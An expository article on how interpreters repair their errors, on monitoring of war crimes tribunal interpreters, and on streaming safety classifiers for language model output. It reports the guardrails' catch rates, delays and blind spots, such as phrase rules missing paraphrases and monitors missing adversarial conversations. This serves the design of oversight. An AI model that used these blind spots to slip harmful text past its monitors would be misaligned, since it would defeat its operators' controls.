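In *A Corpus-based Study of the Impact of Directionality on English<>Chinese Simultaneous Interpreting*, Zhai (2021) had ten professionals and ten students interpret the same two speeches on women's rights, one from English into Chinese and one from Chinese into English. All twenty were stronger in Chinese.

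| Interpreters | Minutes | Repairs | Repairs per minute | Repairs within a word | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals into Chinese | 152.9 | 214 | 1.4 | 65 (30%) | 33 (15%) |
| Professionals into English | 111.6 | 134 | 1.2 | 40 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Students into Chinese | 152.7 | 265 | 1.7 | 94 (35%) | 52 (20%) |
| Students into English | 111.9 | 226 | 2.0 | 81 (36%) | 58 (26%) |

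The rates in this table come from the total counts. Zhai also gives a rate for each interpreter and bases significance tests on these rates, at least two of which are wrong. One professional made 30 repairs in 11.2 minutes, or 2.7 a minute, but the rate given in the thesis is 0.164.

The number of repairs varies a lot between individuals. Another of the ten interpreters, working from the same speech into English, made only one in eleven minutes. That interpreter may have made hardly any mistakes, or may have left them uncorrected. We can't tell which from the number of repairs alone, so it is a poor measure of quality.

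Differences in method also limit comparisons. Levelt counted a repeated word or an "uh" as a repair, while Zhai put these in a separate category. Fellus counted a syllable, word or sentence that the interpreter replaced or repeated with a small change. The figures for professionals are all close to one self-correction a minute, but they are not exact enough to show whether interpreters between Hebrew and English correct themselves less often than those between Chinese and English.

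Researchers disagree about whether interpreters correct a smaller share of their slips than other speakers do. Dayter (2020), in *Variation in non-fluencies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting vs. non-interpreted English*, compared English interpreted from Russian with spontaneous English in about 130,000 words of political speeches, interviews and press conferences. The interpreters had more disfluencies, such as words they broke off or mispronounced, but repaired fewer of them. A lack of spare attention would explain this, though Dayter thinks the interpreters' personal styles may account for the difference in repairs. In an earlier study that Dayter cites, Pöchhacker found that the original speakers at a three-day conference left more slips uncorrected than the interpreters did.

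### Repairs that fail

Zhai counts a repair as a failure if the new version contains an error or departs from what the speaker meant. The professionals failed in 55 of 348 repairs (about one in six), and the students in 110 of 491 (more than one in five).

Numbers caused several failures. When the English speaker said that more than 30 million girls never go on to secondary school, one student said "thirty thousand" twice and then changed it to "three million". Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, so the interpreter has to convert them as well as remember them. The student evidently knew the first number was wrong but could not work out the right one in time. Two others, who had first said that 185 and 190 countries sent representatives, successfully corrected the number to 189.

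Some interpreters introduced a new error into a sentence while repairing it. A student interpreting into English changed "for" to "fight for", which was closer to the meaning, but the subject was "the world", so the verb should have been "fights". Zhai suggests that repairing the meaning left too little attention for the grammar.

Interpreters who correct themselves can also replace something right with something wrong. When the English speaker said that the United States had a responsibility to lead on women's rights, one professional interpreter began to say "United States" in Chinese, broke off and said "United Nations". The interpreter later explained that the name had been hard to hear and that the United Nations seemed more likely to lead, given the subject.

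Zhai counted this as a failure rather than a mid-word repair, although the interpreter had broken off in the middle of a name. The 30% in the table therefore excludes failed mid-word repairs, and the professionals interrupted themselves mid-word somewhat more often than the table shows.

### Why misunderstandings are hard to catch

Interpreters are better at noticing that they have said the wrong word than that they have misunderstood. *Psycholinguistic errors in signed simultaneous interpreting* (Wehrmeyer, 2022) examines interpreters who translated English television news into South African Sign Language. They mainly repaired wrong choices of sign and mistranslations caused by mishearing or misunderstanding the English, and paid little attention to other errors. Wehrmeyer infers that they were checking whether the translation was true, and let slips of form go because of time pressure.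 Errors did not become more frequent as the broadcasts went on, which suggests that the cause was momentary overload rather than tiredness.

These interpreters did catch some of their own misunderstandings, but misunderstandings are harder to correct than other errors. Even in consecutive interpreting, which is easier because interpreters don't have to listen and speak at the same time, students struggled with conceptual errors, in which they had the idea itself wrong. They dealt effectively with errors of vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Students with better working memory repaired more of their conceptual errors, and anxious students repaired fewer.

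Levelt's account explains why interpreters can catch errors in speaking more easily than errors in understanding. Suppose a speaker says that fifteen people died. An interpreter who understands "fifteen" but says "fifty" can notice and correct the slip, because the number spoken doesn't match the number in mind. If the interpreter mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and says "fifty", the two numbers match, so even a careful comparison won't reveal the error.

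To catch the second error, the interpreter needs information from another source. The speaker might add that the victims were all on a bus with twenty seats, the number might be on a slide, or a colleague in the booth might have heard it correctly. Wehrmeyer's interpreters probably noticed their errors of reception when later sentences in the news made what they thought they had heard implausible. Such clues often arrive several seconds late, when the interpreter has moved on and may no longer remember the original words.

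Context can also mislead. The interpreter who said "United Nations" instead of "United States" did compare the name with other information, but that information was a wrong expectation.

For the same reason, a language model that reviews its own output may repeat its mistake, and a monitor can catch the shoe retailer's wrong 60-day limit only by looking up the returns policy.

### Repairing what is not wrong

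Many repairs change words that were already accurate. In Levelt's recordings, 290 of the 959 repairs, or 30%, replaced or added to accurate words that were ambiguous, imprecise or inconsistent with what the speaker had said before. One speaker changed "in the middle" to "in the middle of the paper" because the listener might have thought of the middle of the pattern.

Petite studied eight professional interpreters at four international conferences and found a similar share. According to Dayter's summary, about 28% of their repairs made the wording more appropriate and 32% corrected errors. Most of the rest were repairs within a word, or changes to the message or its order. Petite distinguishes between repairs interpreters make because they have departed from the speech and repairs they make to help the audience. She argues that in both cases interpreters judge their words by whether they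 serve their purpose, and that correctness is only part of this.

Zhai's interpreters explained some of these repairs. One was about to say that China would donate ten million dollars but changed "dollars" to "US dollars" because more than twenty currencies are called dollars. Another professional replaced "them" with "women" in case the audience had lost track of whom the speaker meant.

Interpreters also use repairs to gain time. Şener Erkırtay (2025), in *Self-repair and motivation in legal and medical simultaneous interpreting*, asked seven final-year students to interpret a legal and a medical speech from English into Turkish and then reflect on their work. Repetition was their most common form of self-repair. Repeating words lets an interpreter keep talking while waiting to hear where the sentence is going. The number of repairs the students made was unrelated to how well they thought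 they had performed. Seven students' self-assessments are weak evidence about quality, but they suggest that the students did not see their repairs simply as mistakes.

### What a repair costs

One of Zhai's examples shows how a repair can affect the words that come after it. A Chinese speaker mentioned the 70th anniversary of the United Nations and the 20th anniversary of the World Conference on Women, which Beijing had hosted. In Chinese, "20th anniversary" comes after the name of the conference, so a professional interpreter had translated the first anniversary and said "the World Conference on" before hearing it. English needed the anniversary before the conference name, so the interpreter started again with "the twentieth anniversary of the World Conference on Women" and left out Beijing.

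Suppose this interpreter is 3 seconds behind the speaker and speaks 2.5 English words a second, which is just fast enough to keep pace. The four abandoned words take 1.6 seconds. If the interpreter also hesitates for 0.4 seconds, the repair adds 2 seconds to the lag, bringing it to 5.

Leaving out "in Beijing" saves 0.8 seconds and cuts the lag to 4.2 seconds. Talking 10% faster would recover the other 1.2 seconds in 12 seconds, while the speaker produces the equivalent of another 30 words. During that time the interpreter has more to remember than usual and less time to choose words. In Lee's recordings from 2002, accuracy was much lower in sentences that followed a long lag. An assessor who looked only at the repaired phrase would count the repair as a success and miss these effects.

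If the interpreter had noticed the error sooner and stopped after "the World", the repair would have taken 1.2 seconds instead of 2, a small improvement. Finding a way to continue the sentence would have helped more. "The World Conference on Women in Beijing being twenty years old" is clumsy, but it is no longer than the version the interpreter was aiming for, needs no restart, and keeps the mention of Beijing. Interpreters who can adapt a sentence they have already begun avoid some repairs altogether.

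Repairs within a word are the quickest kind. One professional said "Derec-" and then "Declaration", which would have taken about half a second. Restarting a sentence after ten words would take at least 4 seconds at the same pace, and could increase an interpreter's lag from 3 seconds to 7.

### Errors that interpreters leave alone

Interpreters often sensibly let a small error pass, because a repair takes time and attention they need for the next sentence. Most listeners who hear "eliminate all fors of discrimination" will understand "all forms", so correcting it might take a second and gain almost nothing. But if the interpreter says 30 thousand girls instead of 30 million, no listener can guess the right number, and a correction is worth several seconds even though it may fail.

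Interpreters seem to correct mainly the errors that could stop listeners from understanding them. Dayter describes a study of European Parliament speeches in which Bendazzoli and colleagues found that interpreters generally left mispronounced words uncorrected but completed words they had broken off. A mispronounced word is usually still recognisable, whereas half a word may not be. But Zhai, discussing the same study, notes that the original speakers also left their mispronunciations uncorrected, even though they had no translation to keep up with. Some of these slips may have gone unnoticed.

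Habit also affects how often interpreters repair their errors. Van Besien and Meuleman, whom Dayter also cites, distinguish a lean style of interpreting, which is fluent and avoids corrections, from an abundant style with many clarifications and repairs. The professional who made one repair and the one who made thirty may have had different ideas of what listeners want.

Interpreters can also notice an error and postpone the repair. Şener Erkırtay describes a classification by Dailidėnaitė that includes "no repair", where the interpreter chooses to leave the output as it is, and "delayed repair", where the interpreter waits until they have spare capacity. An interpreter who has given a wrong date might finish the current sentence and correct the date when the speaker pauses. The audience believes the wrong date for longer, but the interpreter is less likely to miss what the speaker says in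 the meantime. The delay does no lasting harm if listeners still remember what the date referred to and have not yet acted on it. At a conference, the interpreter may have a minute or more to make the correction, but a witness who hears a lawyer's question interpreted wrongly may answer it within a second.

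## Monitors who checked court interpreters as they spoke

At the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War, the tribunals seated monitors beside the interpreters to listen to them work. The Nuremberg monitors mostly controlled the speed of the proceedings and replaced interpreters who were struggling, while the Tokyo monitors corrected the interpretation aloud.

### The Nuremberg monitor

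The main Nuremberg trial ran from November 1945 to October 1946 in English, French, German and Russian. In *Interpretation at the Nuremberg Trial*, Gaiba calls it the first major international event to use simultaneous interpretation. Few of the interpreters had worked that way before. According to Gaiba, the monitors checked accuracy, signalled to speakers who were going too fast, and requested a recess when they had to replace a failing interpreter.

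At Nuremberg, twelve interpreters sat at two tables with a single monitor at one end, according to a 1946 telegram from Nuremberg officials to Tokyo (reproduced in Takeda, 2007, *Sociopolitical Aspects of Interpreting at the International Military Tribunal*). Whenever anyone spoke, three interpreters translated at once, each into a different language, so one monitor could not check all three translations word for word.

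Gaskin's *Eyewitnesses at Nuremberg* records the memories of Peter Uiberall, who worked as both interpreter and monitor. He had a separate sound channel in each ear. He said monitoring was less about judging the translation than listening to how the interpreter was speaking, for example whether their breathing showed trouble. Alfred Steer, who ran the language division, knew little Russian but checked the Russian interpreters. He listened for words that sound alike in both languages, such as "tribunal", and replaced an interpreter if the Russian word did not come within about eight seconds.

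These checks could reveal an interpreter who was falling behind, but not one who was fluently saying the wrong thing. A monitor who knew the subject could sometimes do more. Uiberall, who had worked on farms, was monitoring when a witness described how prisoners at Dachau planted potatoes. He heard the interpreter slow down and realised the man knew nothing about farming. On one or two other occasions, a struggling interpreter handed him the microphone and he took over.

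### Slowing the speaker

The monitor had a switch for two lights, a yellow one that meant slow down and a red one that meant stop. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Translation in the courtroom*, the red light also meant that the speaker should repeat what he had just said. The presiding judge, Lord Justice Lawrence, enforced these signals. When a speaker ignored the yellow light, Lawrence tapped his pencil beside his microphone and told the speaker to slow down. Steer recalled that Lawrence halted the trial when the red light came on so that Steer could change interpreters. Uiberall said that the monitors rarely used the red light because they preferred to have a stand-by interpreter take over the microphone. The reserve team was listening in a nearby room and could often hear that a colleague was about to fail.

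Slowing the speaker is a form of oversight that works before there is any output to hold, stop or repair. It gives the interpreter more time for each word and reduces how much is said before the monitor notices a problem. If noticing takes eight seconds, a speaker at 150 words a minute says 20 words in that time, and one at 60 words a minute says 8.

According to the museum, the trial could go no faster than 60 words a minute, well under half the average pace of the European Parliament speeches. Speakers probably often exceeded that limit. *Interpreting at the main Nuremberg Trial* (Baigorri-Jalón, 2016) quotes Lawrence's view that cross-examination went as fast or nearly as fast as in an English court. It also quotes an American prosecutor who promised to slow down after the interpreters complained.

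Slowing down helps an interpreter only if the speaker pauses in the right places. Hans Fritzsche, one of the defendants, saw German lawyers and witnesses respond to the yellow light by stopping mid-sentence, while the interpreter was still waiting for the verb. He wrote that essential parts of some German arguments were lost in translation as a result. He had sent notes urging his fellow defendants to use short, simple sentences, but many ignored him.

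Interpreters could also hold back a single risky word. A German witness who begins an answer with "Ja" may mean "yes", or may mean "well" while thinking. When Uiberall became chief interpreter, he told the interpreters never to translate it as "yes" until they were certain. The wait took a few seconds and could prevent the court from hearing a confession that the witness had not made.

The tribunal allowed much more time for translating the verdict. Steer shut about 25 people in a barracks without a telephone for two weeks to translate it before the judges read it out. The judges left the defendants' sentences out of the text they gave him, in case it leaked.

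### Correcting the Nuremberg transcript

Each day, a third team of interpreters reviewed the previous day's transcript. They listened to the original speech, compared it with the written translation and corrected the text. They could replay a difficult sentence, which neither the interpreter nor the monitor could do in court, but their corrections came at least a day after the lawyers and witnesses had reacted to the errors.

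One interpreter, Virginia Grey, refused to repeat a concentration camp guard's obscene language. He had used a vulgar word for what one had to do to Jews, and she translated it as "ignore". Steer took her aside at the next recess and told her to translate accurately. When the court resumed, she stopped before the offending word and a male colleague supplied it, which made the courtroom laugh. Steer then replaced her. Reviewers could restore the guard's words in the transcript, but the judges had already heard a much milder version of his testimony.

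How much a late correction helps depends on who uses the translation and when. The review protected the judgment better than the cross-examination, because judges writing a verdict months later can work from the corrected text, while a lawyer relies on an answer within seconds to choose the next question.

Reviewers could also make a good translation worse. In Uiberall's translation, Baldur von Schirach, the former Nazi youth leader, admitted to serving a man who committed "murder a millionfold". An editor changed this to "a million murders", and Uiberall was still furious decades later. Elsewhere in his account, he said he didn't think any mistranslations remained in the transcript.

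Only such testimony shows how well the Nuremberg monitors performed. Gaiba explains that no record survives of the exact translations the court heard. The recordings contain the original speeches, and the transcripts in all four languages are polished versions, so nobody can count the errors that monitors caught or missed.

German defence lawyers who understood English also checked the interpreters, and sometimes jumped up to object to a translation. Hermann Göring, the most prominent defendant, made the American prosecutor withdraw a document by pointing out that it referred to clearing the river Rhine, not liberating the Rhineland. According to Gaiba, the interpreter had correctly said "Rhine" and the prosecution had misread the document. Göring had a strong motive to find such mistakes, but he also complained about translations to make the prosecutor lose his temper. A tribunal that relied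 on people like him to catch errors would hear mainly about the ones that hurt them.

### Three levels of control in Tokyo

The Tokyo tribunal, which tried 28 Japanese leaders between 1946 and 1948, ruled out simultaneous interpretation between English and Japanese as impossible. The interpreters waited for the speaker to stop, except when someone read out a document with a prepared translation. Takeda (2008) notes in *Interpreting at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* that this allowed the monitor, who sat next to the interpreter, to add a correction immediately after the interpretation.

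The interpreters were Japanese, and several were foreign ministry officials. The four monitors were Japanese Americans who had spent part of their school years in Japan. A Language Arbitration Board ranked above the monitors, and an American officer announced its rulings in court. One interpreter, Takashi Oka, told Takeda that the tribunal created the monitors and the board because it didn't fully trust the Japanese interpreters.

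Monitors in Tokyo had more authority than those in Nuremberg. They could halt a long speech with a red light, have the court reporter read a passage back, call in another interpreter and change the translation themselves. The chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, once asked Hideki Tojo, the former prime minister, whether a figure of 3,800,000 Chinese losses was in addition to an earlier 2,015,000. The interpreter instead asked in Japanese whether the larger figure included the smaller one. Tojo had already heard the wrong question, but the monitor corrected it within seconds, so he could still answer the right one.

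Watanabe, in *Interpretation at the Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal*, counted the monitors' interventions over the six days of Tojo's cross-examination.

| | Into Japanese | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Passages interpreted | 1,178 | 845 |
| Monitors corrected an error | 60 | 11 |
| Monitors improved the wording | 81 | 6 |
| Monitors explained or gave instructions | 18 | 18 |
| Monitors made an error themselves | 2 | 0 |
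| Errors that monitors missed | 34 | 27 |

By these figures, the monitors caught 60 of the 94 errors in Japanese (64%) but only 11 of the 38 in English (29%). They reduced errors in Japanese from about 8 per hundred passages to 3, and errors in English from 4.5 to 3.

These counts leave out the errors that interpreters corrected themselves. In English, the interpreters intervened 53 times, 81% of them for accuracy, so they corrected about 43 of their own errors, nearly four times as many as the monitors did. The monitors had only the remaining errors to catch, which were probably harder to notice. The interpreters also had an easier task than their Nuremberg colleagues because they worked consecutively.

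Watanabe considers the missed errors minor and the interpretation fairly good. However, her sample is favourable because Tojo testified in the twentieth month of court sessions and the tribunal assigned him experienced interpreters. In the first months of the trial, interpreters had sometimes only summarised what people said.

The catch rates may also be overestimates. Takeda found that monitors corrected five or six errors per half-day session, whereas Watanabe's figures imply about eight. Takeda also found that monitors sometimes "corrected" translations that were right.

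### Who checked the monitors

Takeda suggests two reasons why the monitors intervened so much more often in Japanese. They probably understood the English originals better than the specialised Japanese of the army and the imperial court. They may also have held back in English because the judges could compare the two versions and were impatient with delays. None of the monitors' superiors knew Japanese well enough to judge the Japanese corrections. The officer who announced the board's rulings during Tojo's testimony had studied elementary Japanese for a year.

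The monitor with the weakest Japanese intervened the most. Lanny Miyamoto, who had five years of schooling in Japan, reworded seemingly correct translations 15 times per session. David Akira Itami, who had fifteen years, did so 6 times. Takeda suggests that Miyamoto may have wanted to show that he was doing his job. He would have looked like the most diligent monitor to a judge who knew no Japanese.

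Monitors' mistakes also took effect immediately. Keenan asked Tojo whether he had advocated peace terms with China while a huge Japanese army was occupying much of the country. The monitor, Sho Onodera, tried to clarify the question and added that the situation was contradictory, a word Keenan had not used. Tojo replied that it was not contradictory at all.

The interpreter in the booth was well placed to notice a monitor's mistake but had no authority to challenge it. One interpreter compared himself to a racehorse that cannot tell its jockey he is going the wrong way. Takeda found only one case of an interpreter correcting a monitor during Tojo's testimony, after the monitor had made the same mistake twice.

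### Rulings that came days later

The board dealt with disputes that a monitor couldn't settle. One concerned "naiso", a word for the way a war minister put forward his successor to the Emperor. Keenan was reading from an English translation of a diary that said the minister had "secretly recommended" Tojo, which made the recommendation sound like a conspiracy. Itami noticed that the Japanese original said "naiso", and Tojo then explained that there was nothing secret about it. The board changed the translation to "informal recommendation".

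Itami found this error by comparing the English document with the Japanese one. The interpreter had not caused it, and listening to him more carefully would not have revealed it.

The board's rulings were binding for the rest of the trial but often came late. Its officer spoke on five issues during Tojo's testimony. He dealt with one when it arose and the others between 4 and 16 days after the court referred them, by which time the lawyers had moved on to other questions. A late ruling could still prevent the same mistranslation from recurring, so it was more useful for a common term than for a single misunderstood answer.

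This checking took time. The Tokyo trial lasted two and a half years, while the Nuremberg trial lasted a little over ten months. Takeda reports that historians and participants blame part of the difference on consecutive interpreting and arguments over language.

### Pairs of interpreters and corrections on the record

Courts have mostly avoided full simultaneous interpretation since Nuremberg, partly because courts and lawyers find it harder to monitor, Morris suggests in *Justice in Four Voices*. Israel used it extensively in the war crimes trials of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 and John Demjanjuk in 1987, but the interpreters worked consecutively when interpreting into Hebrew, the language of the official record.

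Interpreters now do much of the checking themselves. American courts commonly assign two to a long hearing, and they take turns of about half an hour. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, a professional body, expects the one who is not speaking to look up terms and help catch names and numbers. That interpreter can pass a note within seconds, but has no switch to slow the speaker and may be busy interpreting a private conversation between the defendant and a lawyer.

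The US federal courts' standards require contract interpreters, as part of their duty of accuracy, to correct any error they discover during the proceeding. They tell the court about the error so that both the mistake and the correction are on the record. But interpreters today have less power over the proceedings than the Tokyo monitors had. When Keenan began a new question before Tojo had finished answering, Itami told Keenan to wait. Watanabe writes that a court interpreter could not do this now and would have to leave it to the judge.

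If the interpreter mistranslates an answer and nobody has relied on it yet, correcting the record is usually enough. A mistranslated question is harder to repair, because the witness's answer may make no sense once the question is corrected. The lawyer then has to ask again, and by then the witness has had extra time to think and may have learned from the first question what the lawyer wants to know.

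## Checking text while the reader is already seeing it

The court monitors could react only to words that someone had already heard. Streamed text passes through a computer before it reaches the reader, so software can delay it for a fraction of a second or change it on the screen afterwards. The better choice depends on how fast a check runs and how much of the answer it needs to detect a problem.

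### Why checking the finished answer is too late

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so a model that generates 40 tokens a second writes about 30 words a second and needs more than 13 seconds for a 400-word answer. A company can hide the answer until a guardrail has checked all of it, but then the reader has nothing to read for those 13 seconds. If the company instead streams the answer, showing the words as the model generates them, a check at the end comes when all 400 words are already on the screen.

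OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for guardrails that developers can add to their applications, describes a setting that controls when users see an answer. By default, the application shows nothing until every guardrail has finished. If the developer turns on streaming, the input checks still run first, but the answer then appears immediately while the output checks run alongside it. OpenAI warns that text that violates the rules may appear briefly before a guardrail triggers. It recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters, and the default for applications that need high assurance or have to comply with regulations.

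How long the reader is exposed to violating text depends on how far the check lags behind it. According to *content streaming*, an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 170 English words, which the model above would write in under 6 seconds.

People read much more slowly than that. At 240 words a minute, a reader gets through about 23 of those 170 words before the signal arrives. If the application then deletes the text, many readers will never read the rest. But deletion does not help when readers skim ahead or take a screenshot, or when software copies the stream as it arrives.

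For fixed phrases, the guardrail can avoid the exposure by checking each piece of text before releasing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a program whose rules each ban a combination of two patterns, wherever they occur in the answer. When a piece of text would complete a banned combination, the program withholds that piece and ends the stream. The shoe retailer, whose return limit is 30 days, might ban the combination of "return" and "60 days". The customer might then see only "You can return them within 60".

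In 101,653 test cases, the program made the same decisions as a slower method that rescans the whole answer whenever a new piece arrives. With 64-character pieces, the program took a median of 30 milliseconds in total to check a 16,384-character answer, while rescanning took 97. However, a rule against "60 days" doesn't catch "two months", and Frost presents the program only as a backstop.

### Judging every token

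A guardrail that responds to meaning needs a trained classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that reads the user's prompt and then each token of the answer as the main model generates it. After every token, it labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe. Because a single bad label may be noise, its developers count an answer as flagged only after two bad labels in a row.

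To train such a classifier, developers need to know where in an answer the harm begins, but human annotators often disagree about the exact token. The Qwen team located it automatically. They cut each harmful answer off after a given token and had several language models complete it. If at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. Because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way, a large language model then read only the text up to that token and checked whether that text was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm, and all later tokens received the same label.

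Because this classifier sees only part of the answer, its F1 is about two points lower than that of a sister model that reads the whole answer. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags). Human annotators marked the first bad sentence in 813 harmful answers, and the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did worse on 569 answers that included the main model's reasoning, which tends to be informal and unstructured. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of those answers.

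Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained their Streaming Content Monitor on labels that took less work to produce. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, and words such as "of" and "the" as benign. This method is crude because even a harmless noun counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may miss subtler kinds of harm.

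Even so, the largest version of the monitor caught 97.2% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it needed the first 18% of a harmful answer, or about 75 words of the 416-word average in FineHarm. Training on partial answers greatly reduced wrongful stops. A classifier of the same size trained on complete answers wrongly stopped 37% of harmless answers when Li and colleagues applied it to partial text.

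The operator can choose how many harmful tokens the monitor must find before it stops an answer. As Li and colleagues raised this number, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users.

These figures come from test answers in the same dataset as the training examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that a monitor using one of Li and colleagues' classifiers caught nearly all harmful answers in FineHarm. A monitor using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of harmful answers in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving. A company whose users ask unfamiliar kinds of questions may get results closer to the second figure.

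Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor run alongside the main model, so they don't have to delay the text, but they require the company to run a second model. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, avoids most of that extra computation by reading the main model's internal activity, which already represents the meaning of the text. It adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. Only a company that runs the model itself can use this method, because renting a model over the internet doesn't give access to the model's internal activity.

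*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it, so it can withhold the token that triggers the guardrail instead of stopping the text after the reader has seen that token. The reader still sees every token before it.

### Releasing one checked sentence at a time

Single tokens often give a classifier too little information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that token-by-token decisions are unstable and cause frequent false alarms, so their guardrail checks sentences. The main model writes its first sentence into a hidden buffer. SentGuard checks that sentence while the model writes the second, and the reader sees it only if it passes. SentGuard then checks the second sentence together with the first, and so on.

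Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations. Some came from a public safety dataset. For the rest, language models wrote safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests. The researchers cut the answers off after various sentences, with more cuts near the point where the harm began, and labeled each piece separately. On one public test set, adding these partial answers to the training data raised the share of harmful answers that SentGuard caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

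Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers. On the same tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught an average of 69.6% within two sentences and wrongly flagged 9.3%. One of the five test sets came from the same collection as SentGuard's training data. Excluding it raises Qwen3Guard-Stream's average catch rate to 77.8% and barely changes SentGuard's. SentGuard's false alarm rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across the test sets.

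Each check takes 36 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues split the text at punctuation marks into pieces of about 10 tokens, often shorter than a full sentence. A model that writes 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds for the next piece, so the check finishes first. In an answer of 16 pieces, only the check on the last piece delays the end of the answer, by 36 milliseconds. If the model waited for every check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes pieces faster than the guardrail can check them, and the delay with the buffer rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

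These figures measure how much later the answer ends. They don't include the wait at the start, when the reader sees nothing until the model has finished the first piece.

### Predicting whether harm is coming

An answer may begin with a promise of bomb-making instructions before it gives any. A classifier that looks for the point where text becomes unsafe may let this opening through. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guardrail that instead predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be.

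The prompts and answers for its training came from four public safety datasets. For each partial answer, four language models each wrote four possible continuations, and an existing classifier scored the 16 completed answers for harm, from 0 to 1. StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

predicted harm = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 completed answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. An answer that has only reached "The" has a low target even if it later became harmful, because most continuations from that point are harmless. Since the targets come from the scores of completed answers, nobody has to decide exactly where the harm began.

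Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers collected by the Qwen team. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the first bad sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same model size, stopped 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%, or about 24 more answers than StreamGuard. On harmless answers that resembled harmful ones, StreamGuard raised false alarms 4.5% of the time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so predicting ahead did not cause more false alarms in this test. The guardrails took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

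When the researchers changed the training target from the average of the 16 scores to the worst one, misses fell to 3.8%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%.

StreamGuard may have learned some of the same mistakes as the Qwen3Guard model it was compared with, because the classifier that scored the continuations is from the same family. The test also favours early detection, since the first bad sentence is the opening one in 91% of the 813 answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent whose advice is good for nine sentences and becomes dangerous in the tenth.

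### How many words reach the reader

Suppose a model writes 30 words a second and produces an answer that is harmful from its first words. The answer is 416 words long and its sentences are 20 words each, both about average for harmful answers in FineHarm.

| Check | Words shown before the stop | Time the model takes to write them |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer is finished | 416 | 13.9 seconds |
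| Azure filter, at the limit of its guarantee | about 170 | 5.7 seconds |
| Streaming Content Monitor, average stop | 75 | 2.5 seconds |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, flag halfway through the first sentence | 10 | 0.3 seconds |
| StreamGuard, latest stop that counts as on time | 20 | 0.7 seconds |
| SentGuard, first sentence fails | 0 | – |
| SentGuard, second sentence fails | 20 | 0.7 seconds |

In Yu and colleagues' tests, SentGuard first flagged text at sentence 1.72 on average. At 20 words a sentence, about 14 words would reach the reader before the flagged sentence.

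A one-sentence buffer adds a delay of 0.7 seconds here, almost all of it spent waiting for the model to finish the first sentence. After that, the reader hardly notices the buffer, because a 20-word sentence takes 5 seconds to read and the next one is ready long before then. The delay is longer with slow models. Kavumba and colleagues' timings imply that Llama 3 70B, a large open model, wrote about 10 tokens a second in their tests, so the reader would wait 2.7 seconds for the first sentence.

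The table assumes that the guardrail catches the answer, but most of the text that gets through comes from answers it misses. Suppose StreamGuard lets through 10 words when it stops an answer on time, 40 when it stops one late and all 416 when it misses one. At the rates above, an average of about 31 words get through per harmful answer, and 20 of those come from the 4.9% of answers it misses. Stopping every caught answer instantly would save at most 11 words, so reducing misses matters more than reacting faster.

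Even a low false alarm rate can stop many harmless answers, because most answers are harmless. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 answers include 100 harmful ones. At its average false alarm rate in the tests, SentGuard would also stop about 7,400 harmless ones. The real number should be lower, since some test sets deliberately include harmless answers that look suspicious. But even at 0.5%, it would stop about 500 harmless answers to catch at most 100 harmful ones. *PGuard* offers a partial remedy, the same kind of two-stage check that Anthropic uses to reduce computing costs. With a sentence buffer, the thorough second check can run while the sentence is still hidden, and the reader of a harmless answer notices only a pause.

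None of these classifiers would catch the retailer's wrong returns limit, because they detect content such as violence, crime and abuse. But a complete sentence usually contains the whole claim, so a program could look up the returns policy while the sentence is still in the buffer.

### Captions that change on the screen

Software that translates captions at a live event has the same problem with word order as interpreters, but it can change words it has already shown. In a method called re-translation, the software translates the sentence again from the start whenever more speech arrives, and replaces the old caption. *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Re-Translation* (2025) credits the method to 2020 work by Arivazhagan and colleagues, and speeds it up by reusing parts of the previous caption.

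For example, while a speaker says "Wir haben den Vorschlag gestern im Ausschuss abgelehnt", the audience might see three captions in turn:

1. We have the proposal
2. We discussed the proposal yesterday
3. We rejected the proposal in committee yesterday

Researchers measure this instability as normalized erasure:

normalized erasure = words deleted over all updates / words in the final caption

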